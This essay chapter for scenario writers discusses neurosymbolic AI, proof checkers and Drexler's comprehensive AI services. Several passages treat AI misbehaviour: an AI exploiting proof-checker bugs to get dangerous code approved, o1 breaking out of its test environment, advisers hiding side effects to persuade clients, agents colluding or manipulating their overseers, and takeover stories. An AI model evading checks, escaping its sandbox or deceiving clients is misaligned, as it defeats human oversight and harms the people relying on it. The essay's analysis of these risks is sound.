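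A programmer would write the identity function as f(x) = x, where x is a variable that the computer binds to whatever number it receives. The rule works for 1111 even if nobody has ever tried that number. Symbols also let a program keep exact records and update them. Marcus prompted the 2019 model GPT-2 with a story in which six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined. The model put the new total at seventeen, while a program that stored the number and updated it twice would get seven.

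But symbols do not explain how a machine could learn the rules, and neural networks are good at learning, so Marcus wants hybrids of the two. Hybrids can also need much less data. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao describes a task with questions such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A neural network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy. A hybrid, in which the network only recognises the objects and a symbolic program works out how they relate, needs 70,000, and still reaches 92% with 7,000.

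### Ways of joining symbols to networks

In the design behind the mathematical results, a network proposes proofs and an exact program checks them. The checking can be mechanical because logicians define a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule (Nesterov 2026, *Can AI truly prove anything?*).

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. Odd numbers have the form 2m + 1 and 2k + 1, where m and k are whole numbers, so the network has to find a whole number c for which

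(2m + 1) + (2k + 1) = 2c

The network proposes c = m + k. The checker computes 2m + 2k + 2 on the left and 2m + 2k on the right, and rejects the proposal. The two sides differ by 2, so the network proposes c = m + k + 1, which makes them match, and the checker accepts it. Because m and k are variables, the proof covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, which testing could not do.

A proof checker makes even an unreliable network useful. If each independent attempt at a hard theorem has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Without a checker, someone would have to pick out the roughly five valid proofs from 500 attempts that might all look convincing.

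The network can also write a program. In a system called PAL, a language model turns a question into Python code, a computer runs the code, and the model puts the result into words. In the frog example, the code would calculate 6 − 2 + 3. The arithmetic is then exact, but the answer will still be wrong if the model misunderstood the question.

Designers can also give the network a symbolic store of concepts to consult and edit. The best known is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 and which now holds more than 25 million axioms. From rules such as "people love their children" and "seeing someone you love makes you smile", Cyc can infer that seeing your daughter would make you smile. Such rules have exceptions, and translating ordinary language into them is difficult. When Marcus and Lenat asked GPT-3 to express a sentence in Cyc's language, its output looked right at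 first but described a date touching a blue object.

### Marcus and the Bitter Lesson

Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* sets out four steps toward reliable AI: hybrid designs, large stores of abstract and causal knowledge, reasoning, and explicit models of the situation a system is dealing with. His central claim is that AI without detailed internal models will "forever resemble GPT-2", getting some things right but remaining unreliable.

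The essay argues against *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which bases its preference for general methods on the history of several fields. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. A similar shift happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so researchers should build in only general methods for discovering them.

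Marcus replied that these were closed problems, and that common sense is open-ended. He gave the example of the Apollo 13 engineers, who had to improvise an air filter before the astronauts ran out of air. His reply has held up poorly, because language models have since become good at open-ended conversation, mostly through more data and computing power, and today's models have no trouble with the frogs. Sutton has not changed his mind either, and told Nature in 2025 that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". But most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who answered a survey that year thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence.

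Sutton's and Marcus's positions are closer than they seem. Sutton praises search, and Marcus points out that AlphaGo combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. A proof checker also fits Sutton's advice, because it contains the rules of logic but no human opinions about which proofs to try. With more computing power, a network can try more proofs.

Mathlib, the library that accompanies the proof checker Lean, is closer to what Sutton warned against. Marcus notes that hundreds if not thousands of people spent years writing its two million lines of formal mathematics. But AI can now write formal mathematics too. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more than eight times as long as Mathlib.

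### From olympiad problems to open conjectures

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, was an early success for hybrids. Geometry proofs often need an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention. A language model suggested one, a symbolic program worked out everything that followed from it, and these steps repeated until the system found a proof. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems, while the best earlier program solved 10.

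In July 2024, AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. Within days, Marcus (2024) predicted in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that ChatGPT-style AI would soon "flame out".

In 2025, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary English. Other entrants used Lean, a formal proof language. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, the start-up Harmonic posted formal proofs for five of the problems.

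On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems, fewer than 10% of the problems the AI was given (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026, *Open No More*). One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that the proof used a completely new construction and was impossible to read without AI help. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by anyone. For the results with Lean versions, people could trust a proof before understanding it because Lean's checker had verified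 it.

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that a computer can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in its top row and c and d below them, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For an n × n table, both formulas have one term for every way of choosing n entries with no two in the same row or column. A 20 × 20 table already gives more than 10^18 terms. There are shortcuts for the determinant, which takes a number of steps that grows only as a power of n. Anthropic's paper proves that the permanent has no such shortcut. Any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least

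2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps for large n, where c is a positive constant. A power of n, such as n^k, equals 2^(k × log n) if the logarithm is to base 2, so Anthropic's expression eventually exceeds every power of n. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, so the exact cost is still unknown. Both proofs have Lean versions.

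### Vindicated or absorbed?

Marcus has a good case that these results support him, because their certainty comes from a symbolic program. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that, by 20 November, mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Automatic checks also supply part of the reward in language models' training, so a checker can influence a model's abilities even when the model later works without it.

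In April 2026 Marcus claimed "massive vindication" for a different reason. The leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, contained a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, which Marcus compared to classical symbolic AI in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. This is weaker evidence, because almost all software contains if-then rules. Belle and Marcus (2026) call the field a "broad church" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. If the field includes every language model connected to ordinary software, its successes give little guidance on what to build next.

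There is also a strong case that language models have absorbed the neurosymbolic route. OpenAI said most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). The results came from an internal model that had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Some results had no Lean version at first, including a proof that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory, for which OpenAI later posted one. This suggests that the model could find the argument without first having a complete formal proof.

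In 2022, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow imagined combining machine learning with symbolic tools, and dreamed of an AI that would fill in the details of his proofs and verify them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written with Gasarch, he writes that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asked whether the model had written each proof in one go, with the proof checker Lean verifying it afterwards, or had used Lean's feedback while writing it. OpenAI had not said. Lean was part of the reasoning only if the model used its feedback; otherwise it just certified the results. Researchers could measure how much a checker contributes by training the same model with and without one and comparing how many new theorems each version proves.

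Marcus was right that exact symbolic tools would make neural networks more reliable. But he also thought AI would need explicit knowledge and models of the world to get far beyond GPT-2, and language models have done so without them. He now says that the first of his four steps has happened and the other three are still to come. For a scenario writer, whether Marcus was right matters less than the fact that language models now use symbolic tools, because a language model with a proof checker comes from the same companies as the AIs in *AI 2027* and depends on the same chips.

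### Hybrids that would change the story

Some researchers are building systems that rely much less on large neural networks. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), present AlexNot, which has no neural network. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few grids before and after a change, then has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, because a short program is more likely to have captured the rule. For example, the program "copy the input" is shorter than a list of every number and its copy.

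AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles at a cost of $35 per million puzzles. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which was higher than either system alone, according to Case and Danger. Both scores are low, since most people can solve most of the puzzles, but a hobbyist could afford to run AlexNot.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that do best on an automatic test. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969 requires.

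Explicit planning can also help robots. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack piece by piece. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of attempts, and the best purely neural model in 34%. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen in training, it succeeded in 78%, while the neural models always failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. But its designers built it for this kind of task, and Marcus concedes that a general system would have to work out for itself which symbols it needs.

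Unreasonable Labs is trying to build a more general system. According to its Business Wire announcement, the start-up raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to connect language models to a graph that maps relationships between concepts. Co-founder Yuan Cao told Transformer that a language model's parameters are fixed after training, which limits it to recombining what it learned, whereas such a graph can keep changing. When an engineer asked for a sheet that was strong, flexible and light, the company's system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, which produced something similar, so the example doesn't show that the graph was necessary.

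Cao's co-founder Markus Buehler has claimed that language models cannot make new scientific discoveries on their own, according to The Information. That claim is no longer tenable for mathematics, but it could still be true of laboratory science, where no program can check a hypothesis in seconds.

### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

Lean began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that computer code is correct, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) recount in *Navier-Stokes and Lean*. If an AI could prove that its programs were safe, people would not have to trust the AI. But someone would first have to write a specification, a formal statement of what "safe" means.

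Suppose a hospital wants a pump that gives patients a painkiller when they press a button, but never more than 10 milligrams in an hour. A programmer writes the specification

D(h) ≤ 10 mg for every hour h

where D(h) is the amount the pump gives between one o'clock and two, two and three, and so on. An AI writes a program that adds up the doses, refuses any that would take the total above 10 mg, and resets the total to zero on the hour. It also writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and Lean accepts it. A patient then receives 10 mg at 1:55 and another 10 mg at 2:05. Neither hour's total is above the limit, so the proof still holds, but the patient has had 20 mg in ten minutes.

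The programmer could apply the limit to every 60-minute period, whenever it starts. That closes the gap, but a pump that never gives any painkiller would also satisfy the rule. A further rule could require the pump to respond whenever the limit allows. Even then, the specification would not cover tablets that a nurse gave the patient earlier.

A badly chosen reward can go wrong in the same way. A specification has the advantage that people can read it before running the program, and a proof covers every case the specification describes, including untested ones. In pure mathematics, the specification is usually short, and experts agree on what it should say. But honesty and kindness are as hard to specify here as in LeCun's guardrails.

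Formal proof can be laborious even when people agree on what is true. *Complexity and Lean* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) discusses a step so obvious that an earlier explanation of the same proof left it out: if a computer can do a certain calculation quickly, it can also quickly do it several times and combine the results. Proving this in Lean is very complicated. AI can increasingly do such work, but that doesn't help people decide what a safe program should do.

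The checker could also be wrong. Bugs in Lean have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such bugs to prove something false. He saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof. A scenario could include an AI that gets dangerous code approved this way. A government could make this much harder by requiring several independently written checkers.

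### Builders and warning signs

If hybrids overtook ordinary language models, formal knowledge and people able to write it would be scarcer than chips. Large Lean projects, for example, used to need teams of volunteers. A university group might then take the lead, or a company that had spent decades writing exact specifications for aircraft or processors. Their advantage would shrink as language models learned to write formal knowledge, and the companies with the most chips could regain the lead.

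Outsiders would see progress first in mathematics, software and other fields where a program can check the answers. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which didn't lead to much outside chess. The comparison probably understates the risk, because AI research consists largely of code and mathematics. Signs that the method was spreading could include mathlib-style formal libraries for biology or engineering, or cheap hybrids that outperform large models on unfamiliar tasks.

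The system's goals would come partly from the specification and partly from the network's training. A checker blocks only what the specification rules out, so if the network had learned bad goals, it could still pursue them in any way the specification allowed, and its proofs would be valid.

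## Comprehensive AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to develop as a collection of systems with limited roles, like a language model and a proof checker that divide one job between them. He calls this model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and describes it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). In it, AI eventually does every task that people can do, at least as well as they do, but no single system does them all or pursues plans of its own.

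A service performs a bounded task with bounded time and resources. A translation system, for example, receives a text, returns it in another language and stops. An excellent translator might need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but would use this knowledge only to translate. If developers select for efficiency as well as quality, they will favour systems that spend no computation on anything else. Drexler writes that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

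The services become comprehensive because one of them develops new services. AI can gradually automate human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, so AI can automate AI research. When a client needs something that no existing service can do, development services build and test one that can. Advances in AI can speed up further advances, as in *AI 2027*, but they come from many separate tools, such as one that designs chips and another that improves training methods. No system has to rewrite itself. Developers can test a fixed version of each product before they release it.

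Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed the model with Drexler, compares it to Drexler's earlier work on nanotechnology. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), he recalls that Drexler promoted nanotechnology as a precise form of manufacturing rather than as machines that copy themselves.

### One drug, many services

Drexler discusses medical research because another researcher, Nate Soares, had used it as a warning. Soares imagined telling a superintelligence to cure cancer, and pointed out that it might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. In Drexler's model, nobody gives the whole task to one system. Applied to a new antibiotic, his account of design work might look like this:

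| Step | What the services do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Compare the likely costs and benefits of several projects | Which project to fund |
| Specify the drug | Turn the request into measurable requirements | Whether the requirements match what they want |
| Design molecules | Propose, simulate and score thousands of candidates | Usually nothing |
| Fill a gap | Build and test a new tool, such as a predictor of liver damage | Whether to rely on the tool |
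| Criticise | Look for side effects and possible misuse | Which candidates to make |
| Test | Plan trials and analyse the results | Whether to test on animals and people, and whether to approve the drug |

The service that designs molecules returns a list of candidates and stops, without pursuing the wider goal of curing anyone. Drexler thinks human decisions need not slow a drug project much, because clients want a say in what they are buying and the law already requires oversight of trials. Other services could predict which proposals people would object to and flag them.

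People can decide well only if the advice they get is honest, and this depends on how developers score the adviser. Suppose a service recommends a molecule. Let p be the chance that the company accepts the advice and V the benefit if it does. An adviser trained to produce results in the world maximises

expected result = p × V

Suppose V, the value of the result if the client accepts the advice, is 10. Hiding the drug's side effects might raise p, the chance that the client accepts, from 0.5 to 0.9, and the adviser's score from 5 to 9, although the drug is no better. Drexler would instead score the adviser on V alone, so that persuasion doesn't raise the score. He warns, however, that customers may still prefer the more persuasive adviser, just as false news stories often attract the most readers.

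### A different story from the single agent

CAIS concerns how AI is organised, so developers can build the services from language models or any other technology. It was an alternative to the best-known scenarios of its time. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one system might improve itself until it was far more powerful than the rest of the world, and the outcome would depend on that system's goals. In Drexler's version, people already have superhuman research, advice and security services by the time someone builds such an agent, so it has no overwhelming advantage.

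The main actors are the many firms that develop services and the people who use them, although Drexler says the model would also work with a few dominant developers. Clients set the goals through their requests. Progress is gradual and mostly visible, because firms can sell each service as soon as it is useful, and small failures usually come before large ones. Drexler suggests that outsiders track how much of AI research is automated, since this would give early warning that progress was about to accelerate.

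The dangers are different too. Criminals and governments could order harmful services, though the pattern of orders might expose them. For example, orders for cooking and delivery make sense from a system that organises food production, but an order for help making a nerve poison should trigger a warning. Competition might favour services that people enjoy but that harm them, such as increasingly addictive games. Services that are safe separately might be unsafe in combination. And because building AI is a service, clients could order an agent with open-ended goals. Drexler thinks somebody will probably build one unless others prevent it, and hopes that strong defences will exist by then.

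One reader of the report asked where the time to prepare these defences would come from, since somebody could connect a planner to a system that carries out plans as soon as superhuman planning was for sale. Drexler had argued that a self-improving general agent, unlike services, would require conceptual breakthroughs. When he reviewed the report in 2023, he conceded that language models seemed to make general agents easier to reach than he had thought. Much of his optimism rests on having a period of preparation, which now looks short.

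### Are agents worth more than tools?

Critics have long argued that people will want AI that acts for them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that AIs that only give information will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than AIs that act and learn from acting. *Tools want to become agents* adds that an adviser may itself recommend being turned into an agent. If it is asked for the best plan using everything its controller owns, it may propose putting itself to work, because the AI is the most capable thing the controller owns. In the antibiotic project, the best plan might be to let the adviser run the laboratory.

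Drexler replies that speed matters mainly in tactics. A missile defence system or a trading program has to react faster than a person can, so people will give it control. A strategy unfolds over months or years. An AI that could choose an excellent strategy could also list several, and a leader could choose among them quickly if necessary. He expects leaders to keep this power because they would gain little by giving it up.

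Ngo doubts that they could keep it. If a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to employ them and might instead tell the AI to maximise shareholder value without limit. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it a more relevant threat than others. Some clients would want an open-ended agent from the start. An investor, for instance, might want an AI that goes out and makes money.

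The market has since favoured agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says companies build agents because users want them, and that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like. But Drexler's model always included agents with limited jobs. A coding agent that spends a day adding one feature to a program and then stops is a service in his sense.

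The supplement's example of o1, an OpenAI model, is a more serious problem for Drexler. The model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Having a bounded task did not limit the methods it would use. He expected efficiency to discourage such detours, but selecting for efficiency encourages a detour when it is the quickest way to finish the task.

### One general model or many narrow ones

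Ngo also saw a dilemma in the model, since powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep his whole impression of them in mind, and he could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use the same mental abilities for most of their work. If many services needed those abilities, putting the abilities in one system would be more efficient.

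Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who bet against Hanson on emulations, turned this into an argument about costs in 2023. Many readers had taken Drexler to mean that developers would train a separate model for each job. A month after the report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, and companies went on to train large general models, called foundation models, that they can adapt to many jobs. Barnett supposed that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it costs $1 billion per task:

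| Tasks automated | Separate models | One adapted general model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the pace of automation differs. With separate models, automation spreads slowly from the most profitable jobs to the least, whereas with a general model almost nothing is automated until the model is finished, and then automation spreads quickly. In practice models become more general step by step, so the change need not be that abrupt.

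Training compute is then the scarce resource, as in *AI 2027*. Barnett thought a firm using a hundredth of the leader's compute would have practically no customers. He still expected specialisation at the end of the process, because a translation service, for example, does not need all the abilities of a chief executive, and small adapted models are cheaper to run.

Drexler's 2023 review similarly concluded that his general picture of AI development still fitted the facts well. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and admitted that language models weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build. He also had not foreseen an AI that has no goals of its own but readily takes on those of a character, even one who plans to conquer the world. He was right about several other things: developers do use AI to produce training data and feedback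 for other AI, language models can predict quite well what people would approve of, and their broad knowledge is compatible with narrow tasks.

Barnett pointed out that sharing a general model creates a safety problem, because a flaw in the model can reach everything built on it. This would weaken the independent checks that Drexler relies on. Suppose three services examine the antibiotic and each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous side effect. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If the services are copies with the same blind spot, the chance is one in ten. Drexler answered in his review that developers can make copies differ through further training and different instructions. That should help, but developers would need to measure how often the copies still make the same mistakes.

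### When services add up to an agent

Drexler argues that a system of services differs from a single agent even if every part is highly intelligent, because the parts can compete and criticise one another and need not share a goal. But somebody or something has to combine them, and Ngo expects an overseer service to do this. It would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to manage long-term plans. If the overseer had goals, it could use all the other services to achieve them. Developers could divide the overseer into smaller services, but Ngo doubts that the result would work as well.

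Two readers of the report debated a case in which one service spends an hour making a plan and another carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. The first reader thought this pair could do almost anything without acquiring dangerous long-term aims, since each service has a short, limited job. The second answered that an hour is long enough to write a plan for curing cancer that includes deceiving anyone who might interfere. The first reader agreed, but thought the danger would be easier to handle in a written plan than inside an agent, because people could inspect the plan before anyone acted on it. This is an advantage, but a company in a hurry could skip the inspection.

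### Ten thousand copies on one problem

AI companies in 2026 sell general models packaged for particular kinds of work, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for programming. This fits Barnett's revision of Drexler's model. A large group of agents working together is harder to reconcile with it. One of Barnett's critics argued in 2023 that copies of a model share values and memories, so they would behave much like one agent if they ever pursued a common aim. Barnett replied that nobody had yet seen copies of GPT-4 coordinate.

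OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how about 10,000 copies of an AI model found a case in which the equations of fluid flow break down, in September 2026. The company had started groups of agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems, six of the seven famous mathematical questions on the list. The agents could run code, search a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For the fluid-flow problem, staff asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

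Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to convert it into a form a computer could check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* adds that the work relied heavily on a strategy that mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed.

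Much of this resembles a service. People chose the problem and moved the agents around, the job had a clear end, and the resources were limited, though not small. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that all the text the agents produced, including their work on other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

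But the agents all ran on the same general model, so they were not specialists. People also could not follow the work closely. According to OpenAI, the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. Reading one every ten seconds would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. OpenAI monitored and isolated the agents, but staff could realistically direct only whole groups. Drexler hoped that dividing AI into parts would make it easier to understand. Here people could understand how the groups fitted together, but most of the reasoning took place within each group.

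It is also unclear how much the teamwork mattered. Single agents produced most of OpenAI's October results, so a large team may mainly save time. OpenAI could test this by giving the same amount of computing to agents that cannot communicate and comparing what they prove with what the team proved.

### General intelligence as a market

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) revive Drexler's idea for a world of such agents. They argue that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, an agent writing a financial report uses a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to calculate trends, and then combines the results. They expect such arrangements to spread because the best general model is too expensive for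 most tasks. Shared technical standards already help agents find one another and exchange work.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes the market that could result. People might design it and separate it from the rest of the economy, or it might grow without a plan. Without that separation, AI agents would take part in the human economy.

Some of the risks are then those of any market. Agents could collude without communicating, since pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high just by observing the market. Harm might result from thousands of small decisions, with nobody clearly responsible. Safety checks also take time and computing power, so agents that run them could lose customers to agents that don't.

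Tomašev and colleagues therefore want to regulate the market as well as each agent in it. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before a risky job, it would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found it negligent. Automatic brakes would slow trading if activity surged, and agents that filled a shared database with repetitive material would pay a fee. The researchers think exchanges between agents may be easier to govern than the hidden reasoning of one powerful system. But the Navier–Stokes messages show that people can record every exchange and still be unable to read them all. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its work.

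The patchwork idea also depends on single agents lacking important abilities. In December 2025 the researchers noted that most models could not handle software tasks longer than three hours. By February 2026 the leading models handled much longer tasks in METR's tests. As individual agents improve, combining different ones becomes less necessary, although cheap specialists may still save money.

A patchwork changes the warning signs in a scenario because there may be no new model to announce or test, and governments that monitored only large training runs would miss the change. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of data. The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a much better program for dividing work among existing agents.

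## Which routes scenario sets included before and after 2020

Hanson's book about ems, or brain emulations, came out in 2016, and Drexler's report on AI services followed in 2019. The official scenario sets published since then contain little about either. Counting mentions would be misleading, because a scenario can name a technology without using it. A route may be absent, or it may appear only in a caveat, as when a writer remarks that AI might need a new design and then continues with the old one. It may also change the plot by affecting who builds the AI, what warning signs outsiders see or what goes wrong.

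The result also depends on the choice of works. A reasonable rule is to include official or widely cited published works about how advanced AI could arrive. Fourteen works or groups of works from 2014 to 2026 are enough to show the pattern, though another selection might change some details.

### Lists and diagrams before 2020

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom listed five paths to an intellect far beyond ours: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological improvement of human brains, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thought that having several paths made superintelligence more likely, since people could try another if one failed. In the scenario most readers remember from the book, a single AI rapidly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's, and the story would be similar whatever method its builders had used. The route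 matters more to Bostrom's advice, such as his warning that research on emulation might produce brain-like AI before it produced a working emulation.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) draws heavily on Bostrom's chapter to build a fault tree, a kind of diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant could fail. The catastrophe is at the top, and below it are six conditions that must all hold for it to happen. One condition is that somebody builds a "seed AI" that can improve itself, which can be either an emulation or a new design. The new designs are an AI with human-level general ability, an AI specialized in programming and AI research, a neuromorphic system that copies part of the brain, and a catch-all category for anything else.

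The tree joins events with AND and OR. An emulation requires scanning a brain AND translating the scan into a digital model AND running the model, whereas any one route is enough to produce a seed AI. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, but invented ones show how the logic works. If each step of emulation independently has a 50% chance of success by some date, emulation has a chance of 0.5³, or 12.5%. If there are five independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

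1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Someone who considered only one of those routes would estimate 10%.

In this model, the route also affects what governments can do. Barrett and Baum suggest that boards reviewing risky research might work well for neuromorphic AI, which could require large dedicated projects. The boards might do much less about an AI that emerged from a network already in use, such as the internet.

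Although Bostrom's list and the fault tree cover many routes, neither has a separate entry for machines that learn by predicting text, the technology that has since taken the lead. Bostrom's specialist, a system below human level in most respects but talented at coding and AI research, comes closest to the AIs in *AI 2027*.

Hanson's and Drexler's stories depend much more on the route, but each writer developed only one route at length. None of these four works is a set of scenarios in which one starts with emulation and another with a different kind of AI.

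### Stories after 2020

Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers wrote short accounts of how AI might take control from people. In Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, societies increasingly hand important work to AI systems that pursue poor substitutes for what people want. In Andrew Critch's "Production Web", AIs trained to maximise output eventually use up the drinking water and oxygen that humans need. Three features are enough to distinguish the best-known stories of this kind: whether AI improves suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems came to have the wrong goals.

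All these stories assume capable, general agents that got their goals from training, but most do not specify the kind of training. Critch's "Flash Economy" is a little more specific, with a breakthrough that combines long-term planning and advanced language processing. In most of the stories, the harmful AI could be a brain-like learner, so they do not depend on language models. They also do not explore how a different kind of machine would change the story.

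Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, committed to a particular technology in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of the coming year, assumed it had happened, and then wrote the next year's history. The story begins with "gigantic multimodal transformers", which are networks like OpenAI's GPT-3 but also trained on images and video. In the story's 2025, developers build such a network into a larger system and use reinforcement learning to teach it Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. A year later, the same method produces useful AI assistants.

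Doubt about the technology comes up mainly in 2023, when self-driving cars have still not arrived. Most people in the story conclude that current methods cannot handle the real world. A minority thinks they would work if the networks were perhaps a hundred times bigger, or could crash a hundred thousand times while learning. Nobody can afford to test this. The doubt is a caveat, because nothing later in the story depends on who was right.

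Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the forecast almost entirely right. The exceptions include Diplomacy, where AI beat humans in 2022 instead of the predicted 2025, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The forecast assumed that language models would keep improving, so its accuracy over about four years is good evidence for that assumption over similar periods.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra assumed that developers would train one powerful neural network on many difficult tasks, from software development to writing novels, with the help of human feedback. She chose this route because it was the most straightforward one she could imagine succeeding with very few new techniques. The danger in her scenario comes from that training, so a scenario with a different route would have to explain the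 danger differently.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) extrapolated the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and projected AGI by about 2027. In its scenario, automated AI research then leads to superintelligence, as it does in *AI 2027*.

In their scenarios, governments and think tanks have mostly varied the speed of progress and the politics around it. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which contains the British scenarios from 2023, lists uncertainties about what the most advanced models will be able to do, who will own them and how safe they will be. A related paper from the same office defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the best models of the time. The definition doesn't specify a technology, but in 2023 the best general-purpose models were language models.

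The 2026 update gives more attention to a new route. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028, partly because of the limits of current designs. The Government Office for Science adds that transformative AI might then need a different design, perhaps one that depends less on scale. A late breakthrough could find institutions unprepared, and China might overtake the United States. The update only sketches these possibilities in a short outlook to 2040, after the main story ends in 2030.

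The OECD's four scenarios, by Hobbs and colleagues, also end in 2030 and range from stalled to accelerated progress. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' five stories, each with two possible endings. The stories differ in whether automated research speeds up progress and whether one developer dominates. In the stories where progress is gradual, narrower systems for particular uses become common. These systems somewhat resemble Drexler's services but, unlike his, result from a plateau.

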